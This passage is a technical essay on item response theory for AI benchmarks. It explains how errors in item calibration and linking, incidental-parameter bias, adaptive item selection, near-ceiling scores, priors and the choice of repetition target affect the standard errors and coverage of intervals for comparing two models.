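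The size of Var(â) depends on the calibration sample. Take an item with a = 1 and b = 0, and N calibration models whose abilities we know and which follow a standard normal distribution. Each model supplies θ²P(1 − P) of information about the discrimination. The average of that quantity over the ability distribution is 0.144, so Var(â) ≈ 1/(0.144N), or about 6.9/N. If all the items are like this one, ignoring the error in the discriminations has the following effect:

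| Calibration models (N) | Var(â) | True standard error of the gap, against the reported one | Coverage of the reported 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 26% larger | 88% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 7% larger | 93% |
| 200 | 0.03 | 2% larger | 95% |

In the comparison of 72% with 70%, the models disagree on 206 items. When the weights are estimated from 50 calibration models, their errors add a variance of about 206 × 0.14 = 29 to the variance of 206 from the answers. The standard error of the gap rises from 0.139 to 0.149, and its interval widens from (−0.18, 0.37) to (−0.19, 0.39). Both intervals include zero, so the conclusion about A and B does not change.

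For the two tables of results mentioned at the start, on the same assumptions, the standard error would be 4% too small with the 93 models in the BFCL table and would need to increase by 22% with the 14 models in the WebArena table. Adding items doesn't remove this shortfall, because it reduces the item error and the luck in the answers at the same rate. The reported interval becomes narrower, but its coverage doesn't improve.

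The figure for N = 12 is rough because it comes from a tangent approximation, which is accurate only for small errors, and here a discrimination of 1 has a standard error of 0.76. If the estimates were normally distributed with that standard error, about one in ten would be negative, and a right answer on such an item would lower a model's estimated ability. With only twelve models, it can also happen that every model above some ability answers the item correctly and every model below it answers incorrectly. The maximum likelihood estimate of the discrimination is then infinite. Analysts usually prevent such results with a prior distribution that pulls extreme discriminations towards the average, which reduces the random error in the weights but adds some bias.

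Comparisons between strong models are affected more than the table suggests. For an item with difficulty 2, which most models in a standard normal calibration sample fail, Var(â) is about 11/N. After calibration on 50 models, a comparison of two models of ability 2 on such items would need a standard error 11% larger. Developers of new benchmarks often aim for items that nearly all existing models fail, and calibration on an older sample gives poor estimates of these items' discriminations.

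Here, N is the number of distinct models. Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying the same model repeatedly may reduce the noise in its answers but doesn't add respondents. They also note that tens or hundreds of models can give a much less precise calibration than the large samples used in human testing. Closely related models reduce the effective N further.

### Different items, and the error in linking two scales

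If A and B answer different items, errors in the difficulties no longer cancel, even under the Rasch model. Their effect is small as long as they are independent. A calibration on N models estimates each difficulty from N answers, and the average of N answers has about 1/N of the variance of a single answer, such as A's own result on the item. Independent difficulty errors therefore increase the variance of the gap by a fraction of about 1/N. For an ability equal to the items' difficulty, the fraction is 1.2/N, which is also the part of Mislevy's increase that doesn't come from the stretched scale. With 50 calibration models, the standard error increases by about 1%.

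But the calculation assumes that both sets of difficulties are on the same scale. Each calibration fixes its own zero, so benchmarks calibrated separately have to be linked, which means estimating the shift between their zeros. One way is to run some models on both benchmarks and use the average difference between each model's two ability estimates as the shift.

Suppose model A took one benchmark, model B took another, and 10 other models took both. Each benchmark has 2,000 items. If P(1 − P) averages 0.2, each benchmark supplies 400 units of information, so A and B each have a standard error of 0.05 and the gap between them has a standard error of 0.07. Now suppose the benchmarks draw on slightly different skills, so that after the shift, the difference between a model's abilities on the two has a standard deviation of 0.5 across models. The average difference over the 10 shared models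 then has a standard error of 0.5/√10, or 0.16.

This linking error enters the gap in full because it shifts every comparison across the two benchmarks in the same direction. Combined with chance variation in the answers, it gives a standard error of 0.17. An analyst who reports 0.07 understates the standard error by a factor of 2.4, and the resulting 95% interval covers the true gap only 58% of the time.

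More items make the coverage worse. With 20,000 items on each benchmark, the reported standard error falls to 0.02 but the true standard error falls only to 0.16, and coverage drops to 22%. More linking models help, but it would take 50 to bring the linking error down to 0.07.

This calculation concerns A's ability on the first benchmark, expressed on the scale of the second. Predicting how A would do on the second benchmark adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.5, because A's ability may differ between the benchmarks just as the linking models' abilities do. More precise linking would not reduce this additional uncertainty.

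Under the 2PL, the two scales can also have different units. A common remedy is the mean-sigma transformation, which shifts and stretches one scale until the linking models have the same mean and standard deviation on both. If the ten linking models have abilities with a standard deviation of 1 on the first benchmark, the stretch factor has a standard error of about 14%. For a model two units above their average, this adds a further error of about 0.28. Frontier models are often this far above the average, because the models that were run on both benchmarks tend to be older.

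The alternative is to link through items that appear on both benchmarks, but the same problem arises if the relative difficulty of these items changes between the two calibration samples. For the 2PL, Robitzsch (2024), in *Linking Error Estimation in Stocking–Lord Linking*, separates the uncertainty from sampling test takers, which produces an ordinary standard error, from the uncertainty from selecting items, which produces what test designers call linking error. A larger calibration sample reduces only the standard error. According to Sheehan and Mislevy (1988), in *Some Consequences of the Uncertainty in IRT Linking Procedures*, it was standard practice to ignore the uncertainty of the linking step.

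To save computing time, Li and colleagues divide each benchmark's items into subsets of at least 100, calibrate each subset separately and link the scales with mean-sigma transformations. They used 90% of their more than 3,000 models for calibration. Every model answered every item, so all of these roughly 2,700 models serve as links. With that many links, even a standard deviation of 0.5 between subsets would give a linking error of only 0.01. Leaderboards that replace old items and retest only a few models on the new ones have far fewer links, so their linking error can be larger.

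### What studies of human tests found

Psychologists have studied the problem since the 1980s, mostly for the ability of a single test taker. The effect grows quickly with the number of parameters per item. Tsutakawa and Soltys found that the variance of an ability under the 2PL rose by up to 30% with a calibration sample of 100, which Mislevy contrasts with the 5.7% for the Rasch model and 50 people. A 30% rise corresponds to k = 1.14 and a coverage of 91%.

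The largest figures come from the three-parameter model, which adds a parameter for lucky guesses. Tsutakawa and Johnson (1990), in *The Effect of Uncertainty of Item Parameter Estimation on Ability Estimates*, compared the conventional method with a Bayesian one on a 1987 mathematics test from the American College Testing Program, and concluded that the conventional method may seriously underestimate the uncertainty when the calibration sample is only moderately large. Mislevy, Wingersky and Sheehan (1994), in *Dealing with Uncertainty about Item Parameters*, found that with a calibration sample of 400, the conventional standard deviations were too small by more than 40% on average, and the ability estimates were also biased. Few AI benchmarks have results from that many models. Even without the bias, a standard deviation that is 40% too small would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval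 to 76%.

All these figures are for one ability, and they include shared errors that would partly cancel in a gap between two abilities. Cheng and Yuan's simulation is closer to a comparison, although they designed it for single abilities. They calibrated 40 retired items from a national mathematics test under the 2PL, first on 2,000 simulated people and then on 200. With each set of estimates, they scored groups of 200 test takers who all had the same true ability, and used the scatter within a group as the true standard error. An item error that shifts the whole group equally doesn't add to this scatter, so the scatter reflects the errors that make equally able test takers differ, which are the ones that matter for a gap.

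At average ability, the scatter was 0.21 with both calibration samples. The 2PL formula predicts about 2% more scatter when the items are calibrated on 200 people than when their parameters are known, far too small a difference to detect in a standard deviation computed from 200 test takers. The conventional standard errors, 0.21 and 0.22, were also accurate at this ability level.

For able test takers, the conventional standard error was much too small. At an ability of 2, the scatter was 0.86, but the average reported standard error was 0.55 after calibration on 2,000 people and 0.57 after calibration on 200. Cheng and Yuan's corrected standard error was much closer, at 0.81 in both cases. They present this as evidence for taking item error into account, but the similarity of the two results is evidence against that interpretation. The variance due to calibration should be about ten times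 as large with 200 people as with 2,000, yet the correction increased the variance by roughly the same amount, about 0.33 with 200 people and 0.35 with 2,000.

The more likely cause is that the test lacked hard items. The hardest had a difficulty of only 0.8, so people with an ability of 2 answered nearly everything correctly, and anyone with a perfect score received an ability estimate of 4. A saturated benchmark would have the same problem, and calibrating it on more models wouldn't fix it.

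Simulations in *Standard errors of estimated latent variable scores with estimated structural parameters* suggest that the paper's large-sample formula also gives valid standard errors with fewer items and test takers.

Mislevy and colleagues describe another remedy, multiple imputation, which needs no formula for the sensitivities. The analyst draws many plausible sets of item parameters from their estimated distribution and scores the test taker with each set. The total variance is the average variance within a set plus the variance of the estimates between sets. In an example with 19 items and 100 students, ten sets gave stable ability estimates but not stable variances, so the researchers used 100 sets for the variances. For a gap between A and B, the analyst has to score both with the same set each time and record the difference. Separate draws would make their shared errors independent,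 so those errors would not cancel in the difference.

### Fixed item parameters in adaptive AI benchmarks

An adaptive benchmark chooses items for each model as the test proceeds, usually those with the highest Fisher information at the current ability estimate. A strong and a weak model then answer mostly different items, so errors in the difficulty estimates don't cancel as they do on a common test. Information also rises with the square of an item's discrimination, so if calibration has overestimated the discrimination by 20%, the item appears to supply up to 44% more information than it does. The algorithm therefore tends to pick the items whose discrimination is most overestimated, which test researchers call capitalisation on chance.

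Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, used a simulation to study the effect of treating item parameters as known. They calibrated a pool of 300 items under the 2PL with 100, 300 or 500 responses per item, then gave adaptive tests of 20, 30 or 40 items to 1,000 simulated test takers at each of 13 ability levels. Ignoring the calibration error biased the estimated abilities by up to 40% of a standard deviation. The bias was substantial with 100 responses per item, and some remained at the extremes of ability even with 500. A fully Bayesian method, which averages over plausible item parameters when selecting items and estimating ability, reduced the bias by up to 84%.

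The formula for k doesn't account for bias, which moves the centre of an interval instead of changing its width. Two models of nearly equal ability should have nearly the same bias on average, so most of it cancels in the difference between their estimates. The biases can't be relied on to cancel when a model of middling ability is compared with one of very high or very low ability.

Hofmann and colleagues' Fluid Benchmarking uses the same basic procedure as the uncorrected tests in that simulation. It calibrates the 2PL on 102 models, fixes the item parameters when scoring a new model, and selects items by maximum information. Its tests use 10 to 500 items per benchmark. A test of 100 items from MMLU's 14,042 would use one in 140, whereas Fink and colleagues' tests used between one in 15 and one in 7.5. Selecting from so many items makes it easier to pick ones whose discriminations are overestimated,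 though Fink and colleagues found no substantial effect of the ratio within their narrow range. Fluid Benchmarking also calibrates with priors that restrain extreme discriminations, so the 40% bias doesn't carry over directly.

There is good evidence that Fluid Benchmarking's point estimates are useful. Hofmann and colleagues used one benchmark to predict models' ranks on a related one. With ten adaptively chosen items, the predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for a rival method using the same number of items. But this comparison doesn't test whether a standard error computed with fixed item parameters is large enough.

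ATLAS, the system of Li and colleagues, depends more directly on its standard errors because they determine when a test ends. If the estimated discriminations are too high, the test may stop too early. The large calibration sample makes this much less likely than a sample of a hundred models would, although ATLAS uses the three-parameter model, which had the largest errors in the human studies. By contrast, Li and colleagues report that tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method for shortening benchmarks, estimated up to 15 abilities per model from only 395 models.

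Li and colleagues check the adaptive estimates against abilities estimated from the whole item bank. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, estimates from 41 items were within 0.157 of the whole-bank ability on average. But both estimates use the same item parameters, so an error in those parameters can affect both and barely change the difference between them. Their tests on held-out model families and newer models address this concern more directly, and they conclude that the item parameters transfer reasonably well. Such tests matter because V_item describes only the chance error of the calibration sample. If an item becomes easier for newer models for reasons unrelated to their ability, even a calibration on thousands of older models will give it the wrong difficulty.

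## Do the intervals contain the true difference when the model is right?

Even if the Rasch model or the 2PL describes the answers exactly, and the standard error includes the errors in the item parameters, a 95% interval for a difference can miss the true value more than 5% of the time. This is because the interval's formula is only guaranteed to be accurate for large samples. It can be inaccurate when a benchmark has results from only a few AI models, or when those models make hardly any mistakes.

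### Many items and few models

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described the first problem in 1948. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of many objects twice, on a scale whose errors have an unknown variance σ². The maximum likelihood estimate of an object's weight is the midpoint of its two readings. The readings lie closer to their midpoint than to the true weight, so the variance estimate, which averages squared distances from the midpoints, approaches σ²/2, half the true value. Weighing more objects doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown weight along with its two readings. Statisticians call these weights incidental parameters. *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) argues that the fault lies in the set-up rather than in maximum likelihood, because a statistical model with a new unknown for every two readings is ill-defined.

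In a human exam, the abilities are the incidental parameters, as Glas explains in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. Thousands of people may take an exam of 40 items, and each person adds a new ability that must be estimated from only 40 marks. Ghosh (1995), in *Inconsistent maximum likelihood estimators for the Rasch model*, proved that if an analyst estimates all the abilities and difficulties together (joint maximum likelihood), the difficulty estimates stay biased however many people take the exam. With K items, the estimated difficulties are too spread out by a factor of about K/(K − 1), and *The Efficacy of Unconditional [Joint] Maximum Likelihood Bias Correction* discusses the usual remedy of multiplying them by (K − 1)/K. For 40 items, the excess spread is under 3%. Winsteps' *JMLE is inconsistent!*, a manual page for a Rasch program that uses joint estimation, argues that the bias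 is inconsequential for most datasets and easy to correct in the rest.

AI data usually have the opposite shape, with more items than models. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks and results from 134 combinations of model and scaffold. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analysed 12 models on 29,309 items. Each new item there adds a difficulty to estimate and only 12 marks to estimate it from, so the item parameters are the incidental ones and the bias falls on the abilities. Because the Rasch model treats abilities and difficulties symmetrically, ability gaps estimated jointly with the difficulties from N models are too large by a factor of about N/(N − 1).

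The factor is easiest to see with two models. In the comparison of 72% with 70% on 500 items, we expect A alone to solve 108 items and B alone to solve 98. Suppose the analyst has no other models and knows none of the difficulties. If both models solve an item, or both fail it, maximum likelihood gives it an infinite difficulty (negative or positive), and the item has no effect on the estimated gap in ability, δ. If only one model solves it, the estimated difficulty is halfway between the two abilities, so the fitted chance that A solves it is σ(δ/2). Maximum likelihood sets this chance equal to 108/206, which makes the estimated gap 2 ln(108/98) = 0.194, twice the correct value of 0.097. The estimate would still be twice the correct value with ten times as many items.

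The usual standard error, computed from the inverse curvature, is also wrong. It is 0.197, but the correct standard error of the doubled estimate is 0.279, so z is 0.98 instead of 0.70. The sandwich covariance with item columns as clusters gives the correct 0.279, but the estimated gap is still doubled.

The table below shows the effect on coverage when the true Rasch gap is 1. The calculation uses the N/(N − 1) approximation, an average P(1 − P) of 0.2 and standard errors from the inverse curvature. The item counts come from WebArena and MMLU.

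| Models in the joint fit | Gap too large by | Coverage with 812 items | Coverage with 14,042 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7.7% | 89% | 22% |
| 93 | 1.1% | 95% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 95% |

Adding items reduces the random error but not the bias, so with 14 models the longer benchmark has far worse coverage. The bias has little effect on comparisons between equally able models, because it stretches gaps and a gap of zero stays at zero. Coverage for these comparisons is 94% with 14 models, whatever the number of items. The bias mainly affects claims about how large a gap is.

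Mathematical results for joint estimation therefore require the numbers of items and test takers both to grow. Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, credit Shelby Haberman with the first such proof, in 1977. Their own theorem allows many missing answers, but assumes that the ratio of items to test takers stays within fixed bounds and that abilities and difficulties stay within a limited range. The errors are then approximately normal, and the variance of a gap is 1/I_A + 1/I_B, the same as with known items. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix*, proved that the estimated gap between two test takers is approximately normal in large samples, even if they answered different forms of a test, and that it has the smallest possible large-sample variance. These theorems describe a limit,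 and a table with 2,400 times as many items as models may be far from it.

Joint maximum likelihood is safe when there are many models and many items. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fits a latent factor model to 1,000 models and all 14,042 MMLU items, and rejects joint maximum likelihood because the number of abilities grows with the number of models. That objection is sound for a short exam, but here each ability is estimated from 14,042 scored answers, so under the Rasch model joint estimation would stretch the difficulties by less than 0.01%.

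For the Rasch model, analysts can multiply the gap by (N − 1)/N, or estimate it from the items that exactly one of the two models solved. The second method gives ln(108/98) = 0.097 without estimating item difficulties. Under the 2PL, fixing the standard deviation of the abilities at 1 moves any uniform stretch from the abilities to the discriminations. But a joint 2PL fit with few models also adjusts each item's discrimination to those models' successes and failures, and multiplying by a single factor can't correct that.

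Most software for human tests uses marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities instead of estimating each one. This removes the incidental parameters in an exam, but in a table of 12 models and 29,309 items it removes only the 12 abilities and leaves tens of thousands of item parameters, each estimated from only 12 marks. The equivalent remedy for benchmarks would be to average over a distribution of item parameters.

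### Simulated standard errors

Takayama and Shimizu provide the best direct test of the sandwich and delta-method formulas for AI data. They drew discriminations and difficulties from uniform distributions and abilities from a standard normal distribution, then generated answers from the 2PL, so the latent factor model was correct. One experiment used 100 items and varied the number of models from 25 to 1,000. Another used 100 models and varied the number of items over the same range. They simulated 100 independent datasets for each setting. For comparison, they also computed bootstrap standard errors from 200 resamples of a dataset.

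The analytical standard errors agreed closely with the bootstrap and with the scatter of the estimates across replicates for right-or-wrong marks, probabilities and mixtures of the two. Errors in the item parameters fell in proportion to 1/√N (fitted from 100 models upwards) and errors in the abilities in proportion to 1/√J, where J is the number of items, as large-sample theory predicts.

This is good evidence that the formulas are correct and the software works. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because Takayama and Shimizu compared averages. They squared the standard errors, averaged the squares over all parameters and replicates, and took the square root. Suppose half the reported variances are 60% too small and the other half 60% too large. The average is then right, but the 95% intervals contain the true value 78% of the time in the first half and 99% in the second, or 89% overall.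 If the intervals that are too narrow belong mostly to the strongest models, comparisons at the top of a leaderboard will miss the true difference most often.

Scatter across replicates also doesn't measure bias, because it is the spread of estimates around their own average, not around the truth. Takayama and Shimizu checked estimates against true values, but for 100 models and 100 items, where the incidental-parameter bias should be small. They also compared standard errors for single abilities, whereas an interval for a difference between two models also needs the covariance V_AB. The same simulations could measure the coverage of intervals for differences directly, since 100 models give 4,950 pairs in every replicate.

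The simulations also had more data than most benchmark tables. Each model answered each item five times in each response format, which makes 500 marks per model on a 100-item test, and the experiment on abilities used at least 100 models. The results therefore don't show how well the formulas work for the gap between two agents in a table like WebArena's, with 14 models and 812 items.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated small groups of 8 to 12 systems, also from a correct 2PL. The estimated rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.993 with the true ones, even when many answers were missing. But each system had 200 to 1,000 trials on every item it took, and Kang evaluated the rankings, not the intervals. An evaluator can rank ten widely spaced systems correctly even if the standard error of every difference is wrong.

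### Where rankings became unreliable

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran a much broader test. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and simulated answers under three latent factor models, for 18,000 conditions in all. They then compared four estimation tools from recent benchmark studies:

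- marginal maximum likelihood
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible parameter sets from the posterior distribution
- variational inference, a faster approximation to that distribution
- a neural "pseudo-Siamese" estimator, which uses one network for the models and another for the items

The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few AI models or when their abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions are common in AI data, where abilities can form clusters or a long tail. The simulated answers came from the same kind of latent factor models that the tools fit, so the rankings could still be unreliable when the formula for the answers was correct.

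Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) had the same two difficulties in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, which used results from 2,211 models on six leaderboard benchmarks. The R package mirt, which uses marginal maximum likelihood, converged on the two benchmarks with 541 and 756 items but not on the four with 1,192 to 12,032. They attribute such failures to items that nearly every model answers the same way, among other causes. The variational package py-irt ran in their simulations but was substantially less accurate than the other methods, so they left it out of the analysis of real benchmarks.

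The shape of the ability distribution matters because many estimators assume it is normal. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions*, warn that this assumption can bias both item parameters and abilities when the true distribution is skewed or has several peaks. They estimate the shape from the data instead, but a dozen models provide little information for doing so. Analysts may also deliberately choose models whose abilities are not normally distributed. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranked models by overall capability, took one from each of several equal intervals and added a few from the top and bottom. This selection covers the difficulty range well but produces a flatter distribution than a normal one.

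Poor approximations can also make intervals too wide. Mandujano Reyes added a normal approximation to the last layer of the pseudo-Siamese estimator and found that only 2 of the 66 pairs among the 12 models were clearly separated, even though the estimated abilities ranged from about −7 to 7. With 29,309 items and independent answers, the standard error of a difference in accuracy is at most 0.4 percentage points, so a lead of one percentage point would give a z of at least 2.4. Chance variation in the answers therefore can't plausibly explain why the other 64 pairs weren't clearly separated, and the approximation probably overstates the uncertainty. The validation compared predicted with observed success rates on held-out answers, which doesn't test whether an interval for the difference between two models has the right width.

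The same paper reports another failure of a normal approximation. When discriminations and difficulties varied together, predicted probabilities were off by 0.18 to 0.26 on average, and fitting the approximation to ten times as much data did not help. With the discriminations fixed, the error fell to about 0.08. Mandujano Reyes attributes the larger error to the product a(θ − b), in which errors in the discrimination a and the difficulty b multiply. But fixing the discriminations leaves out their uncertainty, which has to be included when comparing two 2PL abilities.

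### Near-perfect scores

Near-perfect scores, where the straight-line approximation is least reliable, cause trouble even if the item parameters are known. Suppose A solves 49 and B solves 47 of 50 items that all have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The abilities are ln(49/1) = 3.89 and ln(47/3) = 2.75, a gap of 1.14. The variance of each is one divided by the number of right answers plus one divided by the number of wrong ones. The standard error of the gap is therefore

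√(1/49 + 1/1 + 1/47 + 1/3) = 1.17,

and the delta-method interval runs from −1.16 to 3.44.

Nearly all this variance comes from A's single mistake and B's three. Adding easy items barely reduces it. A model with one mistake in 50 items has a standard error of 1.01 for its ability, and a model with one mistake in 5,000 has a standard error of 1.00. In Mandujano Reyes's data, 88% of the items supplied almost no information (less than 0.0001) at the ability of the strongest model, compared with 44% at the midpoint of the ability range.

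Near the ceiling, a higher score can look like weaker evidence of a difference between two models. If one model answers 25 of 50 questions correctly, comparing it with a model that answers 47 correctly gives z = 4.17, while comparing it with one that answers 49 correctly gives z = 3.71. The estimated gap in ability grows with the score, but its standard error grows by a larger proportion.

A likelihood-based interval does not use the delta method's straight-line approximation. For each possible gap δ, the analyst finds the pair of abilities with that gap that makes the data most probable. The interval contains every δ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 (half of 1.96²) of the overall maximum. For 49 correct answers against 47 out of 50, it runs from −0.95 to 4.17. It extends further upwards than downwards because one mistake in 50 is compatible with a very high ability but not with a very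 low one. For 72% against 70% on 500 items, the likelihood-based and delta-method intervals are nearly identical.

If A solves all 50 items, the delta method fails on the log-odds scale, as before. On the accuracy scale, it gives the perfect score a standard error of zero. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets a perfect score on 50 such items 36% of the time, and when two such models are compared, at least one does so 60% of the time. If an evaluator discards those results, the reported coverage applies only to a selected set of repetitions.

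The likelihood-based interval for 50 against 47 runs from 0.14 upwards without limit. It excludes zero, but concluding from this that the models differ in ability is too strong. Their results differ on three items, and A wins all three. If they were equally able, one or the other would win all three with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. The 1.92 cutoff used for the interval is a large-sample approximation, which is unreliable with only three disagreements.

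The Rasch model allows an exact interval. When only one of the two models solves an item, the probability that it is A is σ(δ), whatever the item's difficulty. If A is the solver in all three such items, the smallest gap compatible with that result at the 2.5% level satisfies σ(δ)³ = 0.025, so δ = −0.88. The exact interval runs from −0.88 upwards, so it doesn't settle which model is more able. With thousands of items and dozens of disagreements, using the exact interval makes little difference.

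### What a prior repairs

A prior on the abilities keeps every estimate finite by pulling it towards the centre of the prior, which is called shrinkage. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses normal priors for both models and items to stabilise a joint fit with many more items than models. The following table shows the example with a normal prior that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its intervals are based on the curvature of the posterior distribution at its peak.

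| Method | 49 against 47 | 50 against 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 1.14 (−1.16 to 3.44) | No finite estimate |
| Likelihood-based | 1.14 (−0.95 to 4.17) | No finite estimate (0.14 upwards) |
| Normal prior | 0.40 (−0.85 to 1.66) | 0.66 (−0.66 to 1.97) |

The prior gives a perfect score a finite ability estimate and narrows the intervals, but it shrinks the estimated ability gap between scores of 49 and 47 by almost two thirds. It lowers A's estimate more than B's because A's is higher and A's answers provide less information about its ability. If the prior describes the models well, this is a reasonable correction, since very high scores are partly luck. The 95% intervals based on the exact posterior distribution then contain the true difference 95% of the time on average over models drawn from the prior, though not for every pair of models.

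Intervals for the difference between two strong models can have very poor coverage when both abilities are far from the centre of the prior. Suppose the true abilities are 5 and 3, which correspond to accuracies of 99.3% and 95.3% on these items. The stronger model gets a perfect score 71% of the time. When it does, and the weaker model gets 47 items right, the upper end of the interval is 1.97, which is below the true difference of 2. If the weaker model scores higher than 47, the upper end is lower. Over all possible scores, the interval contains the true difference about 16% of the time. This can happen with frontier models if an evaluator centres the prior on an older calibration sample and the items are too easy for the scores to outweigh the prior.

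The amount of shrinkage also depends on how many items a model took. With the same prior, a model that solves 20 out of 20 items gets an ability estimate of 2.13, and one that solves 47 out of 50 gets 2.16. The perfect score ranks lower because 20 items provide less evidence against the prior. A leaderboard with tests of different lengths would favour longer tests among models that score well and shorter tests among models that score badly.

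Penalties on item parameters can introduce another error. In an analysis of MMLU, Takayama and Shimizu used a weak penalty of this kind and allowed discriminations to be exactly zero. The estimated discrimination was zero for 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items. They calculated standard errors as if the set of zero-discrimination items were fixed, although another sample of models could produce a different set. The delta method can't include that uncertainty, because its linear approximation requires that a discrimination can move in both directions, and one at zero can only move upwards.

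## Is the claim about these questions or about questions like them?

An interval's coverage depends on what counts as repeating the study. An evaluator could rerun two models on the same items, give them new items of the same kind, or test them on subjects and task families outside the benchmark. The same observed gap has a different standard error in each case.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A answers 50 correctly and model B answers 52. If neither model ever changes an answer, a rerun would reproduce B's lead exactly, so the lead has no error as a claim about these 100 questions. On 100 new questions, each score would typically move by about five, and A could easily come out ahead.

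### One gap, three standard errors

Let d be A's mark minus B's mark on an item, which is 1, 0 or −1. Three variances determine the error in its average:

- r, the variance of d when both models answer the same item again, averaged over items
- q, the variance of A's expected lead between items of the same subject
- s, the variance of A's expected lead between subjects

For m subjects with n items each and one answer per item, the variance of the average gap is

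- same items, new answers: r/(mn)
- new items, same subjects: (r + q)/(mn)
- new subjects, new items: s/m + (r + q)/(mn).

Wang calls the variation between runs prediction noise and the variation between questions data noise.

Suppose a benchmark has 57 subjects with 100 items each, and A leads by 2 points. Within a subject, the paired difference d has a variance of 0.30 per item, so the two models' marks differ on roughly 30% of the items. A's expected lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 8 points, so s = 0.08² = 0.0064. Suppose also that r accounts for 0.18 of the 0.30 and q for the other 0.12.

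| Target | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same items, run again | 0.6 points | 0.9 to 3.1 | 3.6 |
| New items, same 57 subjects | 0.7 points | 0.6 to 3.4 | 2.8 |
| New subjects like these 57 | 1.3 points | −0.5 to 4.5 | 1.6 |

A has a clear lead on these 57 subjects, but the data don't establish that it would lead on other subjects like them. If A's lead is normally distributed across subjects, with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 8, B is better in about 40% of subjects, so a different set of 57 could favour B overall.

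The standard errors for the three targets also shrink with different kinds of extra data. Running every item many times would reduce the first standard error to almost zero and the second to 0.5 points, but the third only to 1.2. Even with unlimited items in each of the 57 subjects, the third would be 1.1 points and z would be 1.9. With the same lead and 100 items per subject, reaching z = 1.96 would take about 90 subjects.

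The standard error for new subjects is the standard deviation of the 57 observed subject gaps, here about 9.7 points, divided by √57. An analyst can compute it without knowing r, q and s separately. The standard error for the same items requires repeated runs, because an analyst can't separate r from q with only one answer per item.

### Running the same items again

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the difference between the first two targets on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a site for coding practice. They ran 16 models five times on each problem under each of two prompts. Pooling one model's 495 marks under a prompt and treating them as independent gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems.

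This is because, on average, a model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five on 80% of the problems. Five runs on one problem therefore provide little more information about new problems than one run does, and a rerun on the same problems gives nearly the same score.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated the coverage of several 95% intervals for a single model's accuracy. These are the results for a simulated model with the same mean and variances as Qwen-Plus:

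| Interval | Width | Coverage for the same problems | Coverage for new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variance only | 4.1 points | 93.6% | 34.7% |
| All 495 marks pooled | 8.4 points | 100% | 66.6% |
| Problems and runs both resampled | 17.3 points | 100% | 95.6% |

The choice of target also affects comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 69.1% of the problems and Qwen-Plus 63.6%. For the same 99 problems, the published run-to-run variances give this gap a standard error of 1.6 points, so z = 3.5. For new problems, however, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs at the 95% level, including this one.

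They conclude that repetition has limited value for a single score, because unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%. Wang finds repetition more useful for comparing two models, because prediction noise in the difference between them is typically larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise.

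The two findings are compatible. A single score includes all the variation in difficulty between problems. When two models answer the same problems, much of that variation cancels, but the randomness in their separate runs doesn't. Zhou and colleagues also used a low sampling temperature (0.3) for most models, which makes answers more repeatable.

MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, runs each model four times per question and reports the pooled interval. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) checked this choice with a simulation that treated the success probabilities from a fitted 2PL as the truth, kept the questions fixed and generated 1,000 new evaluations for each model and benchmark. Of five methods, the pooled normal interval came closest to the nominal 95% coverage, at 95.99%.

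This good result probably comes from two errors that offset each other. Pooling makes the normal interval too wide for fixed questions that vary in difficulty, but the interval has zero width at a perfect score. The Wilson interval, which also uses the pooled marks but keeps some width at a perfect score, had 98.83% coverage.

A method that estimated each question's variance from its own four runs had only 87.75% coverage. Such an estimate is a quarter too low on average, which alone would lower the coverage to about 91%. Zhou and colleagues correct this bias by multiplying the estimate by R/(R − 1), where R is the number of runs.

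MathArena's check applies only to reruns of the same questions. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the median correlation between two runs on the same problem was 0.74. If MathArena's runs were as strongly correlated, an interval for new questions would need to be about 1.8 times as wide as the pooled interval.

### New items of the same kind

Researchers disagree about whether a comparison of two models should target the fixed benchmark or the underlying ability. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers the fixed benchmark the right target for comparing two models on the same problems, reporting results on a published benchmark and auditing an item bank. Wang accepts that target only if the specific questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions or a list of important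 open problems. Wang thinks that for most benchmarks, evaluators care about the underlying ability.

Both positions are defensible, but they support different claims. "A scores higher than B on this benchmark" is about fixed items, while "A is better than B at programming" is about a population of tasks. People who use a leaderboard to choose a model will rarely give that model the benchmark's own questions, so they need at least the standard error for new items.

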